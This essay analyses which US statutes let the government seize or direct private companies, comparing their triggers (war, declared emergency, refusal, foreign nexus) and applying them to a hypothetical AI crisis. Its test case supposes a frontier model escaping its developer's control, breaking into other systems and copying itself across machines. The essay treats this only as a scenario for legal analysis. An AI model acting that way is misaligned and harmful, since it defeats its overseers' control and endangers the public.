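# What must happen before the US government can seize or direct a company, and which trigger suits an AI crisis

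## What a trigger is and which US powers carry which

Several federal statutes, some more than a century old, let the US government take over a private company's property or give the company orders it must obey. Congress attached a condition to each of these powers. Lawyers and policy analysts often call such a condition a trigger. It may be a war, a declared national emergency, a company's refusal to fill an order, or only an official's judgment that the step is necessary. The government cannot use the power until the trigger is met, however urgent the situation looks to a president.

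A handful of American companies, known as frontier developers, build the most capable AI models, and federal officials have begun to intervene in what these companies release. In 2026 the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, officials, cloud providers and developers appear to have improvised that decision, and it remained unclear who had the authority to make it. Congress wrote most of the available statutes with munitions, steel or foreign money in mind, and each could help in an AI emergency only if its trigger were met.

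### Seizure and direction

A seizure power is authority to take possession of a company's property or run its facilities. A direction power is authority to order a company to do something, or to stop, while its owners keep it. One statute can hold both. The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* provision, section 4882 of title 10, lets the President order products from a manufacturer in wartime, and the manufacturer must put that order ahead of its other business. If it refuses, the government may take the plant and make the goods itself. (The U.S. Code is the official compilation of federal statutes.)

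The Defense Production Act of 1950, the statute that comes up most often in discussions of AI, now lets the President direct a company but not seize it. Under its first title, in the U.S. Code section *Priority in contracts and orders*, the President can make a company accept certain contracts and perform them first, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities". The original Act also had a title for requisitioning property, but Congress let that title expire in 1953, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense.

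In practice, directing a company can have much the same effect as seizing it. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests that the government could use the Defense Production Act to claim most of the computing power that frontier models need. That would amount to a ban on training such models anywhere else, and would resemble nationalization even though the government had seized nothing. She adds that it is contested whether this is feasible, and past practice gives grounds for doubt. LawAI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* notes that no administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War. During the COVID-19 pandemic, agencies used the priority power to get masks and ventilators made faster, a much smaller intervention than stopping a company's main line of work.

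A power's trigger determines when the government may act, and its reach determines what the government may do and to whom. The two vary independently. The Defense Production Act is easy to trigger, since the President need only judge an order useful to national defense, but its reach is limited because the President cannot take the factory. Section 4882's trigger is demanding, but once it is met, the government can occupy a plant. A crisis may also meet a power's trigger but fall outside its reach. Section 4882 covers plants that can make arms or supplies for the armed forces, and it is an open question whether that includes model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model and let anyone who holds them run it on suitable hardware.

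### The parts of a trigger

Most triggers start from an event. For section 4882, the event is actual or imminent war. For section 3816 of title 50, the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry* provision, the event is that a company "refuses or fails" to fill a government order for military goods. Section 3816 therefore covers a willing company that cannot deliver as well as one that refuses, while section 4882 allows seizure only from a manufacturer that refuses.

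Someone must then decide that the event has happened. Congress usually names the President, who can delegate some powers and keep others. An executive order of January 1991, reproduced in a note to the U.S. Code's *Procurement of ships and material during war* section, gave agencies the power to place orders under section 3816 "except for the taking authority". Officials below the President can therefore direct a company under that section, but the decision to seize its plant stays with the President.

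Many statutes also require a finding, a formal statement by an official that the necessary facts exist. Findings range from nearly automatic to fairly exacting. To give a contract priority under the Defense Production Act, the President need only deem it "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". To control how a material is distributed in the civilian market, the President must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the defense need cannot otherwise be met without a serious dislocation of the market. President Trump made this finding for protective equipment and ventilators in March 2020. A finding can be a single sentence, such as Trump's statement in a memorandum of June 11, 2026, that "conditions exist which may pose a direct threat to the national defense" (The Jerusalem Post, *Donald Trump invokes defense production act,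 citing limited capacity, supply chains*). In October he determined that shortfalls in energy production were a national defense risk (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). Congress has widened the Act's definition of national defense several times.

Some triggers also require a foreign nexus, meaning that the threat, the owner or the transaction must be linked to a foreign country or person. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, the basis for most US sanctions, requires a threat that comes wholly or substantially from abroad. Sections 3816 and 4882 and the priority power have no such requirement, though this makes little practical difference for section 4882, since a war normally involves a foreign enemy.

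A statute can limit both how long a power exists and how long each use of it lasts. Section 3816 has no expiry date and sets no deadline for returning a plant. The Defense Production Act has had a sunset clause since 1950, so most of its powers end on a fixed date unless Congress renews them. Once they lapse, the government cannot use them, even in a crisis that clearly meets the trigger. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) traces one extension, from January 30 to September 30, 2026. Section 2004 of the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Authorizing Extensions* (2026) then moved the date to December 11, 2026, in a stopgap spending law that took effect in early September. As of December 5, those powers therefore had six days left. Taxpayers for Common Sense counts at least two lapses in the past forty years, one of them in October and November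 2025.

### The steel seizure of 1952

*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) is the leading U.S. Supreme Court case on what happens when a president acts without meeting a trigger. American troops were fighting in Korea, and the steelworkers' union had called a nationwide strike for April 9, 1952. A few hours before the strike was due to begin, President Truman ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills and keep them running. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to stay on as operating managers for the United States. The companies obeyed under protest and sued.

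Two statutes at the time, the Defense Production Act and the Selective Service Act of 1948, allowed the President to take property on certain conditions. The Defense Production Act's requisition title was then still in force, and the Selective Service Act's seizure provision survives today as section 3816. The government admitted that the conditions had not been met. It called the Defense Production Act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming" for the crisis and relied instead on the President's own powers under the Constitution.

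The Court ruled against Truman six to three. Justice Hugo Black wrote for the majority that the power to issue such an order had to come from an act of Congress or the Constitution, and that neither granted it. He said command of the armed forces did not include a right to seize private property to keep a strike from stopping production. He also pointed out that in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected letting the government seize plants in such emergencies.

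The Court's decision did not depend on doubt about the danger. Chief Justice Fred Vinson stressed in dissent that the companies had given no reason to reject Truman's finding that a stoppage would imperil national defense. Truman had troops in combat and had proclaimed a national emergency sixteen months earlier. But the 1948 act applied only when a producer refused or failed to fill a government order, whether or not there was a war or an emergency. Justice Tom Clark observed that the administration had made no effort to follow that procedure. An emergency that satisfies one statute therefore does not satisfy another that sets a different condition.

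Justice Robert Jackson's concurring opinion supplied the framework that courts and lawyers still use. He sorted presidential acts into three categories:

- When Congress has authorized the act, expressly or by implication, the President's authority is at its maximum.
- When Congress has neither granted nor denied the authority, the President acts in a "zone of twilight", and the result is likely to depend on events more than on legal theory.
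- When the act is incompatible with what Congress has expressed or implied, the President's power is at its "lowest ebb" and can rest only on whatever the Constitution gives the President alone.

Jackson put the steel seizure in the last category because Congress had already legislated on when the government could seize industrial property, and Truman had used none of the routes it provided. By this reasoning, a president facing a new kind of crisis can be in a weaker position with a statute whose trigger is unmet than with no statute at all, because a court may read the trigger as a limit on presidential power. The justices differed on how far to limit the President. Clark thought that if Congress had set no procedure, the President's power to act would depend on how serious the situation was, and Justice Harold Burton left open what the President could do about an imminent invasion or attack.

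### The main authorities

Jackson saw no need for an unwritten emergency power, because Congress had already granted so many written ones that become available upon a war or a proclamation. The Attorney General had counted ninety-nine of them in 1939. The table below lists ten authorities that either bear on an AI company or offer a useful comparison, though not all are emergency powers. In the table, a national emergency declaration is a proclamation under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, and it makes powers in other statutes available. In an is-informed letter, the Commerce Department tells one company that it now needs an export licence for a named item.

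| Statute | Trigger, in its key words | Who decides | Foreign nexus | Seizure or direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial mobilization (U.S. Code, title 10, § 4882) | "In time of war or when war is imminent"; for seizure, the company also "refuses" an order | President, through the head of any department | None stated | Both |
| Transportation systems (U.S. Code, title 10, § 2644) | "In time of war" | President, through the Secretary of Defense | None stated | Seizure |
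| Trading with the Enemy Act (U.S. Code, title 50, § 4305) | "During the time of war" | President | Yes: a foreign interest in the property | Both |
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (U.S. Code, title 50, §§ 1701–1702) | "Unusual and extraordinary threat", plus a national emergency declaration | President | Yes: a threat from abroad and a foreign interest | Direction; seizure only of foreign attackers' property, after hostilities or an attack |
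| Communications Act (U.S. Code, title 47, § 606(c)) | Proclamation of "war or a threat of war", "public peril or disaster" or "other national emergency", or a need to preserve US neutrality | President | None stated | Both, for radio stations and devices |
| Selective Service Act (U.S. Code, title 50, § 3816) | The company "refuses or fails" to fill a government order | President | None stated | Both |
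| Defense Production Act, Title I (U.S. Code, title 50, § 4511) | "Necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | President, or agencies by delegation | None stated | Direction |
| Foreign investment review (U.S. Code, title 50, § 4565) | A transaction that "threatens to impair the national security" | President, after a committee's review | Yes: a foreign buyer or investor | Direction |
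| Is-informed letters (Export Control Reform Act, U.S. Code, title 50, § 4801 onward) | "Unacceptable risk" of a restricted end use, in the regulations' words | Commerce Department | Yes: an export, or release to a foreign person | Direction |
| Dodd-Frank Act, Title II (U.S. Code, title 12, § 5383) | "In default or in danger of default", with "serious adverse effects on financial stability" | Treasury Secretary, in consultation with the President | None stated | Seizure, of financial companies only |

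The triggers are generally harder to meet for stronger powers. Officials can direct a company on little more than a finding, while most of the seizure powers require a war, a proclamation or a refusal. The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, is an exception. It lets the government take over an entire company in peacetime, with no refusal and no declared emergency. It doesn't cover AI developers, and none of the ten triggers mentions AI, but the Act shows that Congress has been willing to write such a power.

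### The crisis these triggers have to meet

The test case for all of these powers is a dangerous failure of an American frontier developer's model. For example, the model might escape its developer's control and break into other computer systems, or millions of people might gain access to it before it turns out to give useful help to those planning mass harm. The company's owners and data centers are American. No foreign state caused the failure, stands to gain from it or stole the weights. When the crisis begins, no president has declared an emergency over it, and the company may or may not be willing to cooperate. The government wants to be able to stop the model from running, secure its weights and, if the company cannot or will not do either, take control of the machines.

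The test case assumes peacetime, meaning that no war is under way or imminent. This excludes conflicts like the 2026 war between the United States and Iran, which The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026) reported in June had strained American munitions reserves. If an AI model failed during such a conflict, a president could argue that the country was "in time of war" and use wartime powers against a company with no connection to the fighting.

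This situation is narrower than those in which people usually expect Washington to take over an AI company. The Cairo Review lists four developments that could push the government that way: a model that crosses a recognized danger threshold, a major advance that regulators learn of too late, military dependence on the models, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. It calls these triggers too, but they are political pressures that might make a president want to act. Even overwhelming pressure could leave every legal condition in the table unmet. A foreign rival would make the legal problem easier than a purely domestic failure would, because several of the statutes require a threat from abroad.

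## The case for requiring war or armed hostilities

Seizure takes more from a company's owners than almost any other government action. They lose control of the plant, their staff answer to federal officials, and the government obtains the firm's secrets. People who would allow this only in war argue that taking a factory is proportionate when the government is already asking citizens to risk their lives.

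A war is also hard to invent, because soldiers, foreign governments and reporters would all know whether one was happening, while officials may need only a sentence to issue a finding. In peacetime, a war trigger would stop officials who wanted a company's technology for political or commercial reasons, but a trigger that depends on their own judgment might not. Because wars end, a power that depends on one should lapse without any president having to give it up.

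### The wording of the statutes

Section 4882 of the U.S. Code, the industrial mobilization statute, allows both compulsory orders and seizures only "in time of war or when war is imminent," so the President cannot use it even to place an order in peacetime. Anyone who defies an order in war faces up to three years in prison. In 1994 Congress extended use of the section from the Secretary of Defense to the head of any department, but kept the war condition.

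Section 2644, on transport, is stricter about timing because it applies only in time of war, not when war is "imminent". It lets the President take over any transportation system to move troops and war material, "or for other purposes related to the emergency". According to the U.S. Code, the section comes from an act of August 1916, which President Wilson used to take control of the railroads in December 1917. A data center is not a transportation system, so the section matters here mainly as a model for tying what the government may do with seized property to the emergency that justified taking it.

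The Trading with the Enemy Act applies "during the time of war". Section 5(b) lets the President direct the use of "any property in which any foreign country or a national thereof has any interest", and take title to the foreign interest itself. As worded in the U.S. Code, it covers friendly countries as well as hostile ones. In wartime, a president might therefore try to use an allied investor's stake in an American AI company to give the company orders, but could take title only to the investor's share.

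The International Emergency Economic Powers Act has a confiscation clause with a lower threshold, which Congress added in October 2001. The clause requires that the United States be "engaged in armed hostilities" or have been attacked by a foreign country or foreign nationals, in addition to the emergency declaration that the whole Act requires. The President must also determine that the foreign owner of the property planned, authorized, aided or took part in the hostilities or attack. In an order reproduced in the U.S. Code, President George W. Bush determined on March 20, 2003, that the United States and Iraq were in armed hostilities, and he confiscated blocked funds of the Iraqi government and its state banks. Because the clause covers only foreign-owned property, a President could not use it to confiscate an American developer's model weights, even if foreign attackers had used the model.

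### What counts as war

Congress has declared war eleven times, in five wars, most recently against Romania in June 1942. Since then it has sometimes authorized a president to use force, as it did against Iraq in 1991 and 2002, and presidents have sometimes fought without its approval. The Congressional Research Service's *Declarations of War and Authorizations for the Use of Military Force*, a 2014 survey of more than 250 standby powers, explains how these cases differ in domestic law:

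- A declaration of war makes all the wartime statutes available at once, because it creates a state of war even before any fighting.
- An authorization to use force makes none of them available by itself.
- Undeclared fighting can make many of them available if it amounts to a state of war. The survey puts sections 4882 and 2644 in this group, and it reads the Trading with the Enemy Act the same way.

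Some statutes require a declaration of war. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows fifteen days of wiretapping without a court order after "a declaration of war by the Congress", and undeclared fighting, however extensive, does not trigger that power. Section 4882 has no such words, although Congress evidently knew how to require its own vote.

Courts have not always accepted that reading of the bare word "war". One law gave prosecutors extra time to bring fraud charges "when the United States is at war", and a court held that the 1991 Gulf War did not qualify, even though Congress had authorized it. Courts also refused to let the military try civilians "in time of war" unless Congress had declared one. Congress later rewrote both laws to cover undeclared conflicts. Military courts, by contrast, have applied similar wording to fighting that Congress neither declared nor authorized.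 If a company challenged a seizure under section 4882, both sides would therefore have precedents to cite.

The end of a war can be as unclear as its beginning. The Congressional Research Service dates the end of the state of war with Germany to October 1951 and with Japan to April 28, 1952, both more than six years after the fighting stopped. The United States was still legally at war when President Truman took possession of railroads through the Secretary of the Army on May 10, 1948 (Truman Library, *Possession, Control, and Operation of Certain Railroads*, 1948), and still at war with Japan when he seized the steel mills in April 1952. This weakens the claim that powers tied to a war trigger end automatically, since Congress and the President may have reasons to leave a war formally open.

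### Who decides that war is imminent

Section 4882 doesn't define "imminent" or specify who decides whether war is imminent. For statutes that depend on a state of war, the Congressional Research Service concludes that the executive branch decides "in the first instance" whether one exists, unless the statute provides otherwise. Presumably the executive branch would also decide whether war is imminent. So the President would announce that war was near, a department would send the order, and the company would have to comply or risk prosecution while it sued.

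The company could argue from the wording of section 4882, which lets the government seize a plant that "in the opinion of" the department head could readily convert to making arms. The section does not use that phrase about war. A neighboring statute on arming ships applies in war and also whenever "the President determines" that a foreign power threatens American security with force. A court could infer that Congress uses explicit language when it leaves a question to an official's opinion, and that the government must otherwise prove that war is imminent.

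Even so, extending the trigger to "imminent" war removes much of what makes a war trigger attractive. The evidence for a coming war is usually secret intelligence, which neither the public nor the company can check. Sometimes the decisive evidence is the President's own plan to attack, so the President can satisfy the trigger by making the plan. Section 2644 doesn't have this weakness because it requires an actual war.

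### The Trading with the Enemy Act, 1917 to 1977

Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act in October 1917, six months into the war with Germany, giving the President a wartime power over foreign exchange and gold. In March 1933 the country was at peace, but its banks were failing. Two days after taking office, President Franklin Roosevelt cited the Act to close every bank in the United States. Three days later, Congress amended section 5(b) of the Act so that the President could use it in war or in "any other period of national emergency declared by the President". Congress also approved everything that the President and the Treasury had done under the section since Roosevelt took office on March 4.

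According to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code, Congress extended the power in 1940 to more kinds of foreign-owned securities. In December 1941, during a declared war, it let the President take, use and sell foreign-owned property. Because the 1933 trigger was still in place, the President could also use the new powers in peacetime emergencies. Truman declared an emergency over Korea in December 1950, and the North Korea sanctions based on it continued under this Act until President Bush ended them in June 2008.

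In 1977 Congress deleted the words about national emergencies, so that section 5(b) again applied only "during the time of war". It allowed restrictions already in force to continue, with yearly renewals, which is how the North Korean sanctions lasted so long. For new peacetime emergencies it passed the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which left out the authority over purely domestic transactions and the general power to take title to foreign property. Congress restored some power to confiscate in 2001, but limited it to cases of hostilities or an attack.

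Defenders of a war trigger can draw two conclusions from this. Once an emergency was enough to invoke a wartime power, presidents used it for decades against countries with which the United States was not at war. When Congress reconsidered, it decided that an emergency could justify freezing property but that taking ownership generally required a war or something close to one. Because Congress had considered which trigger suits which power, its decision supports their case better than an abstract argument about severity.

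But the events of 1933 also count against requiring a war. The President faced a domestic panic with no foreign enemy, and he used the only convenient statute even though it required a war. Congress approved within days, and its hurried amendment stayed in force for forty-four years. If the law provides no power for a serious peacetime crisis, a president may stretch a war power to cover it, and the expanded power may outlast the crisis.

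### A domestic AI failure

The main objection to a war trigger is that an AI failure inside an American company would not by itself satisfy it. In *Bas v. Tinghy* (1800), an early Supreme Court case on undeclared fighting with France, Justice Bushrod Washington described war as a "contention by force between two nations". An escaped model is not a nation, so it could shut down hospitals and power stations across the country without creating a state of war. The failure might meet the trigger if the model attacked a foreign country's systems and that country prepared to retaliate, but by then the government would have missed its chance to contain the failure early.

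A defender can reply that Congress can act quickly when a danger is obvious. On December 8, 1941, Roosevelt asked for a declaration of war on Japan, both houses passed it, and he signed it. Congress could pass a law to seize one company's data centers just as fast. This reply is reasonable for a crisis that builds over weeks, but weak for a model that is copying itself to new machines by the hour. It is also weak for a danger that only a few officials and engineers understand, whereas in 1941 every member of Congress knew what had happened at Pearl Harbor and who had done it.

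### The 2026 war with Iran

An unrelated war could also make these powers available against an AI company, and the fighting with Iran in 2026 may have done so. The United States and Israel attacked on February 28, though Congress had not declared war. Three days later, Anderson (2026) wrote in *The Law of Going to War with Iran, Redux* that the attack pushed even the executive branch's generous view of presidential authority to its limits. On May 1 President Trump told Congress that hostilities had "terminated", so the legal deadline for its approval did not apply. His letter also suggested the war might be far from over, according to PBS News' *Trump says deadline for Congress to approve Iran war doesn't apply* (2026). In July he notified Congress that "military action" had restarted after a months-long ceasefire, according to CBS News' *Military action against Iran formally restarted last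 week, Trump told lawmakers*. The administration was still pursuing the war in late November, when Anderson (2026) wrote in *Congress’s Options for Ending the Iran War* that even the incoming Democratic majorities would lack the votes to override a veto.

These events plainly satisfied the "armed hostilities" condition for confiscating foreign property. CBS News' *Treasury Department plans to use Iranian assets to help U.S. Gulf allies* reported that the Treasury planned in June to use Iranian assets to help Gulf allies recover from the damage. The confiscation clause covers foreign property, so it poses no risk to an American developer.

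It is harder to tell whether the other three statutes would apply. On the Congressional Research Service's reading, months of strikes between two countries could well be a state of war without any declaration, but the 1991 Gulf War ruling supports the opposite conclusion. Executive branch lawyers have long held that a president may use force without Congress if the operation's "anticipated nature, scope, and duration" fall short of "war in the constitutional sense", as Brookings' *Using military force in Iran* describes. A president who told Congress that the fighting was too limited to be a war, and then told a company that the country was "in time of war", would have to argue that "war" means different things in the Constitution and in the statute.

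The administration has shown some willingness to claim wartime powers. In September the Justice Department was planning to revive prize law, the rules for capturing ships in wartime, to take Iranian oil tankers. The government last used those rules in the Spanish-American War, according to CBS News' *Trump administration reviving centuries-old prize law*. In *Prize Courts Are Still Good Law*, Brett and Evans (2026) thought the plan misunderstood modern naval warfare but accepted that the law remains valid.

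The President has had a reasonable argument for using section 4882 since February 28. During the ceasefire, a company could have cited the May letter to argue that the war was over, and the government could have replied that another war was imminent. If an American model had escaped its developer in December 2026, the President could have cited the conflict in the Persian Gulf to try to place compulsory orders with that developer. The President could not have made that argument if the model had escaped a year earlier.

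Congress could prevent opportunistic use of a distant war by requiring a link between the war and the company. The confiscation clause already requires a close link, since the owner must have joined in the attack. The link in Section 4882 is looser, since the plant need only be able to make arms or necessary supplies for the armed forces. Tightening that link would protect developers, but it would also remove the only way a war trigger could help with a domestic AI failure.

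A declared war is hard to invent because Congress must vote for it publicly. One existing law requires a similar vote but does not require an enemy. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission may suspend licenses, recapture nuclear material and order plants to operate when it finds this necessary to the common defense and security, but only after Congress "declares that a state of war or national emergency exists". A reactor accident with no foreign cause could meet that condition if Congress declared it a national emergency. A similar rule for AI would cover a domestic failure, provided the government had time to wait for the vote.

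## The case for requiring a declared national emergency

A president can declare a national emergency within hours, without waiting for Congress to vote. George W. Bush declared one three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The main advantage of this trigger over a war trigger is that it doesn't require an enemy or fighting, so a domestic AI failure could meet it as readily as a foreign attack could.

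A declaration is also public and carries the President's name. By contrast, on June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a confidential letter telling it to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, and the company withdrew them from all users. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence but did not explain which intelligence uses the models made possible. Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. If the power had depended on a declared emergency, the President would have had to announce it and identify the law he was using. Voters would have known whom to hold responsible, and Congress could have passed a law to end the emergency.

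But the declaration confers no power by itself. It activates only the statutes that Congress has tied to an emergency, which is why Truman lost the steel case despite his 1950 proclamation. *One Emergency After Another* (Diamond, 2026) counts nearly a hundred provisions for which the declaration is the only precondition. Most have nothing to do with running a company. For example, one mentioned in The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* lets the President waive rules on dumping garbage at sea. Of the ten authorities compared earlier, only the International Emergency Economic Powers Act and the radio provision of the Communications Act use a declared emergency as a trigger, and other proclamations can also trigger the radio provision.

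### The steps of the National Emergencies Act

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 because old emergencies had never ended. According to the writer Becky Little, a Senate committee formed in 1973 found four still in effect. They were Roosevelt's banking emergency of 1933, Truman's over Korea and two of Richard Nixon's. The Act cut off the powers that rested on them and set a procedure for new ones, which the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* lays out:

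1. The President declares the emergency in a proclamation. The Act doesn't define an emergency or ask for any evidence of one.
2. The President immediately sends the proclamation to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal.
3. The President names the statutes that he or other officials will use. He can do this in the proclamation or in later published orders, but no official may use an emergency power until he has done it.
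4. The President and the agencies keep an index of their significant orders and rules, and promptly send copies to Congress, confidentially where necessary. The President also reports on spending, within ninety days of the end of each six-month period.
5. Within six months of the declaration, and every six months after that, each house of Congress "shall meet to consider a vote" on ending the emergency.
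6. The emergency lapses on its anniversary unless the President publishes a notice of renewal in the preceding ninety days and sends it to Congress.

For a company, the third step is probably the most useful protection, because the company then knows which law to read and, if necessary, challenge. Bush's 2001 proclamation listed nine sections, mostly about staffing the armed forces and the Coast Guard. President Trump's COVID-19 proclamation of March 13, 2020, relied on a power to relax the rules of federal health programs. Neither gave the government control of a private business. A president who declared an emergency over an AI model would need to name a statute that allowed such control, and the declaration would achieve little if none existed.

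Both presidents backdated their emergencies, Bush to September 11 and Trump to March 1. Backdating probably would not protect an official who had acted too soon, since the U.S. Code forbids the use of emergency powers "unless and until" the President specifies them. If agents entered a data center on Monday and the President named the statute on Wednesday, the company could argue that the agents had no emergency power on Monday. The White House would therefore need to prepare its list of statutes before a fast-moving crisis.

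Under the fifth step, an emergency that no member of Congress challenges can continue for years without a vote. The wording suggests that Congress must vote on every emergency twice a year, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Emergencies Act*, both houses seem to treat it as permission for a fast-track vote if a member introduces a resolution.

Publicity also has a drawback that matters more for AI than for most emergencies. Suppose a company discovers that a model it has released gives real help with building a biological weapon. A proclamation would reveal to every user what the model can do, possibly before the company could cut off access or recall copies. The Act lets the President send some orders to Congress in confidence, but it makes no such exception for the declaration itself. A president could describe the threat in general terms, but Congress and the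 public would then have less to judge.

### The votes needed to end an emergency

The 1976 Act originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which needs a majority in each house but no presidential signature. The Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress could not use such resolutions to override the executive. In 1985 Congress changed the Act to require a joint resolution, which the President can veto.

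If every member votes, a joint resolution to end an emergency needs 218 of the 435 representatives and 51 of the 100 senators to pass. The president who declared the emergency will usually want to keep it and can veto the resolution. Overriding the veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators. So 34 senators or 146 representatives can preserve an emergency even if every other member of Congress votes to end it. As Anderson noted about the war with Iran, the Democratic majorities that take office in January 2027 fall short of two-thirds. They would face the same obstacle if they tried to end an AI emergency.

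President Trump declared a national emergency at the southern border on February 15, 2019, to pay for a wall. Congress passed resolutions that year to end it, but Trump vetoed them and the emergency continued. President Biden ended it on January 20, 2021, his first day in office, in a proclamation that called it "unwarranted". Congress succeeded in ending the COVID-19 emergency on April 10, 2023, when Biden signed its joint resolution instead of vetoing it.

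The Act gives a committee fifteen days to report a resolution ending the emergency and the full house three more days to vote, then allows the same periods in the other house. A resolution that took the full time at each stage would reach the President after 36 days, or later if the houses passed different versions. Either house can vote to change its own timetable. Five weeks is quick for Congress, but officials who controlled a company's model could copy its weights on the first day. Ending the emergency would stop further use of the powers but would not undo what officials had already done. The Act preserves "any action taken" before the end date that was not yet finally concluded, along with pending proceedings and penalties already incurred.

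These limits weaken the claim that Congress controls the trigger. Congress can supervise an emergency and embarrass the President, but it can reliably end one only with the President's consent or a very large majority. The yearly renewal also depends on the President, who decides whether to renew the emergency while using its powers. A bill from the Office of Rep. Chip Roy (2026) would require Congress to approve renewals, so the President would have to find the votes.

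### The emergencies now in force

About fifty declared emergencies are in force. The Preamble counts forty-eight, and other counts run slightly higher. The exact number is hard to establish. For example, the Brennan Center for Justice's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) lists one about Iran that dates from April 1980 and that no president seems to have ended or renewed. It should have expired in 1981 under the automatic lapse rule.

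The oldest emergency that presidents have kept renewing also concerns Iran. President Carter declared it on November 14, 1979, during the hostage crisis, and the Brennan Center listed it as still in force in June 2026, 46 years later. The government has used its powers for many purposes besides freeing the hostages, who came home in January 1981.

Most of these emergencies support sanctions on foreign governments, traffickers or terrorists, rather than control of American industries. But their number shows that a declaration rarely marks a brief, exceptional period. A New York Times analysis carried by The Spokesman-Review found that presidents declared about seven emergencies per four-year term between January 1981 and January 2025. They declared emergencies more often than they ended them, so the total grew.

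Trump's second term has tested whether this trigger keeps emergency powers out of ordinary policy disputes. On his first day back in office in January 2025, he declared an energy emergency, saying that insufficient production was "an unusual and extraordinary threat". Agencies then relied on the declaration to keep coal plants open and shorten environmental reviews. Diamond argues that the shortage was a pretext, because the same administration was blocking wind power. He also finds that Trump issued about as many emergency orders outside the sanctions statute in one year as any predecessor since 2000 had issued in four or eight. That count includes every proclamation and executive order containing the word "emergency", so it measures how often the White House used the word rather than how many new emergencies it declared. The energy declaration is better evidence, because Trump used it to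 waive limits on federal investment under the Defense Production Act, and the waiver requires only a declared emergency.

A president could therefore declare an emergency over an escaped model without much legal difficulty. But he could do the same over a model that was merely inconvenient, such as one whose answers angered the White House. If Congress let the president seize a company after declaring an emergency, with no further condition, publicity would be the company's main protection. Publicity is worth having, especially compared with a confidential letter, but it seems too little protection on its own against a power to take over a plant.

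### The requirement of a threat from abroad

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires the President to declare a national emergency over a particular threat. That threat must be "unusual and extraordinary", endanger national security, foreign policy or the economy, and come wholly or in substantial part from outside the United States. The President may use the Act's powers only against that threat, and must declare a new emergency to use them against another.

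The first condition is easy to satisfy, because presidents have applied the phrase to long-running problems and an AI system breaking into hospitals really would be unusual. The requirement of a foreign source is the serious obstacle, because the threat in the test case has none. The energy emergency did not have to meet this requirement because Trump did not use this Act.

A government lawyer might point out that the threat's source need only be foreign "in substantial part". If the model copied itself to servers in several countries and launched attacks from them, some of the danger would be coming from abroad by the time the President acted. The company could answer that a threat's source is where it began, even if it later spreads abroad. This answer seems stronger if the government wants to give the company orders than if it wants to block payments to the foreign server owners.

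A widely released model is harder to classify. If foreign groups were using it to plan mass killings, the President could plausibly declare that the threat came substantially from abroad. The Act could then justify cutting off those groups' access. It would be a poor basis for shutting the model down for Americans, since its powers cover foreign exchange, dealings with foreign countries and nationals, and property in which foreigners have an interest. An official might try to reach the company through its foreign shareholders, as under the Trading with the Enemy Act, but their stakes would not make the threat foreign.

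Lawyers have suggested using an emergency that already exists. In May 2019 Trump issued Executive Order 13873, which declared an emergency over foreign adversaries' ability to exploit weaknesses in American information and communications technology. An AI model is clearly information technology, so the subject fits, but the Harvard Law Review found that the order would have been an even weaker basis for the restrictions on Anthropic's models than export control law. The order is poorly suited to a product that an American company makes and sells, because it is meant to control technology coming into the country and has officials identify particular countries or people as foreign adversaries.

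The Harvard Law Review was discussing restrictions on foreign users. The argument would be weaker still for a domestic failure with no foreign participant, because officials would have no adversary to identify. The company could also argue that a model escaping its developer is a new threat, which needs a new declaration. Trump could issue one within a day, but he would still have to identify a foreign source of the threat. His 2020 order on the electric grid had the same limitation. It protected power equipment inside the United States on the ground that foreign adversaries were "creating and exploiting vulnerabilities" in the grid.

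The Berman Amendment might also limit the Act's use against AI models. It bars the President from using the Act to restrict "informational materials", a category Congress created to protect the exchange of things like books and films. According to the Harvard Law Review, a model and its answers arguably qualify, and a company that sued over the Anthropic letter in June 2026 has made that argument. If courts accepted it, the President might be unable to stop people from using a model even if the threat clearly came from abroad.

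A determined president could probably stretch the 2019 emergency to cover an American model that a foreign adversary had tampered with or was operating. But covering a model that failed by itself would require him to ignore the words that distinguish this Act from a general domestic emergency power.

### Radio stations and wire facilities

Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, which appears in the U.S. Code as section 606 of title 47, needs no foreign source. It lets the President close communications facilities, remove their equipment or place them under a government department, with compensation to the owners. Its subsections set different triggers for radio and for wire:

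| | Radio, subsection (c) | Wire, subsection (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A proclamation of war or a threat of war, of public peril or disaster, or of another national emergency; or a need to preserve US neutrality | A proclamation of "a state or threat of war involving the United States" |
| Further judgment by the President | The step is necessary for national security or defense | The step is necessary for national security and defense |
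| What he may close or take over | Radio stations, and certain devices that give off radio waves | Facilities and stations for wire communication |
| Time limit | None stated | Six months after the war or threat ends, or earlier if Congress so resolves |

Congress added the wire subsection in January 1942, a few weeks after Pearl Harbor, which helps explain its narrow trigger. The radio subsection is much easier to activate. If a model escaped, a president could invoke the radio power the same day by proclaiming a national emergency, or perhaps only a "public peril".

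The President could perhaps close any wireless networks or satellite dish at a data center, but the computers that run a model aren't radio stations, because they do their work without broadcasting anything. Their circuits do give off faint radio waves, but the power to close devices covers only those that could serve as a navigational aid more than five miles away, which a server plainly could not.

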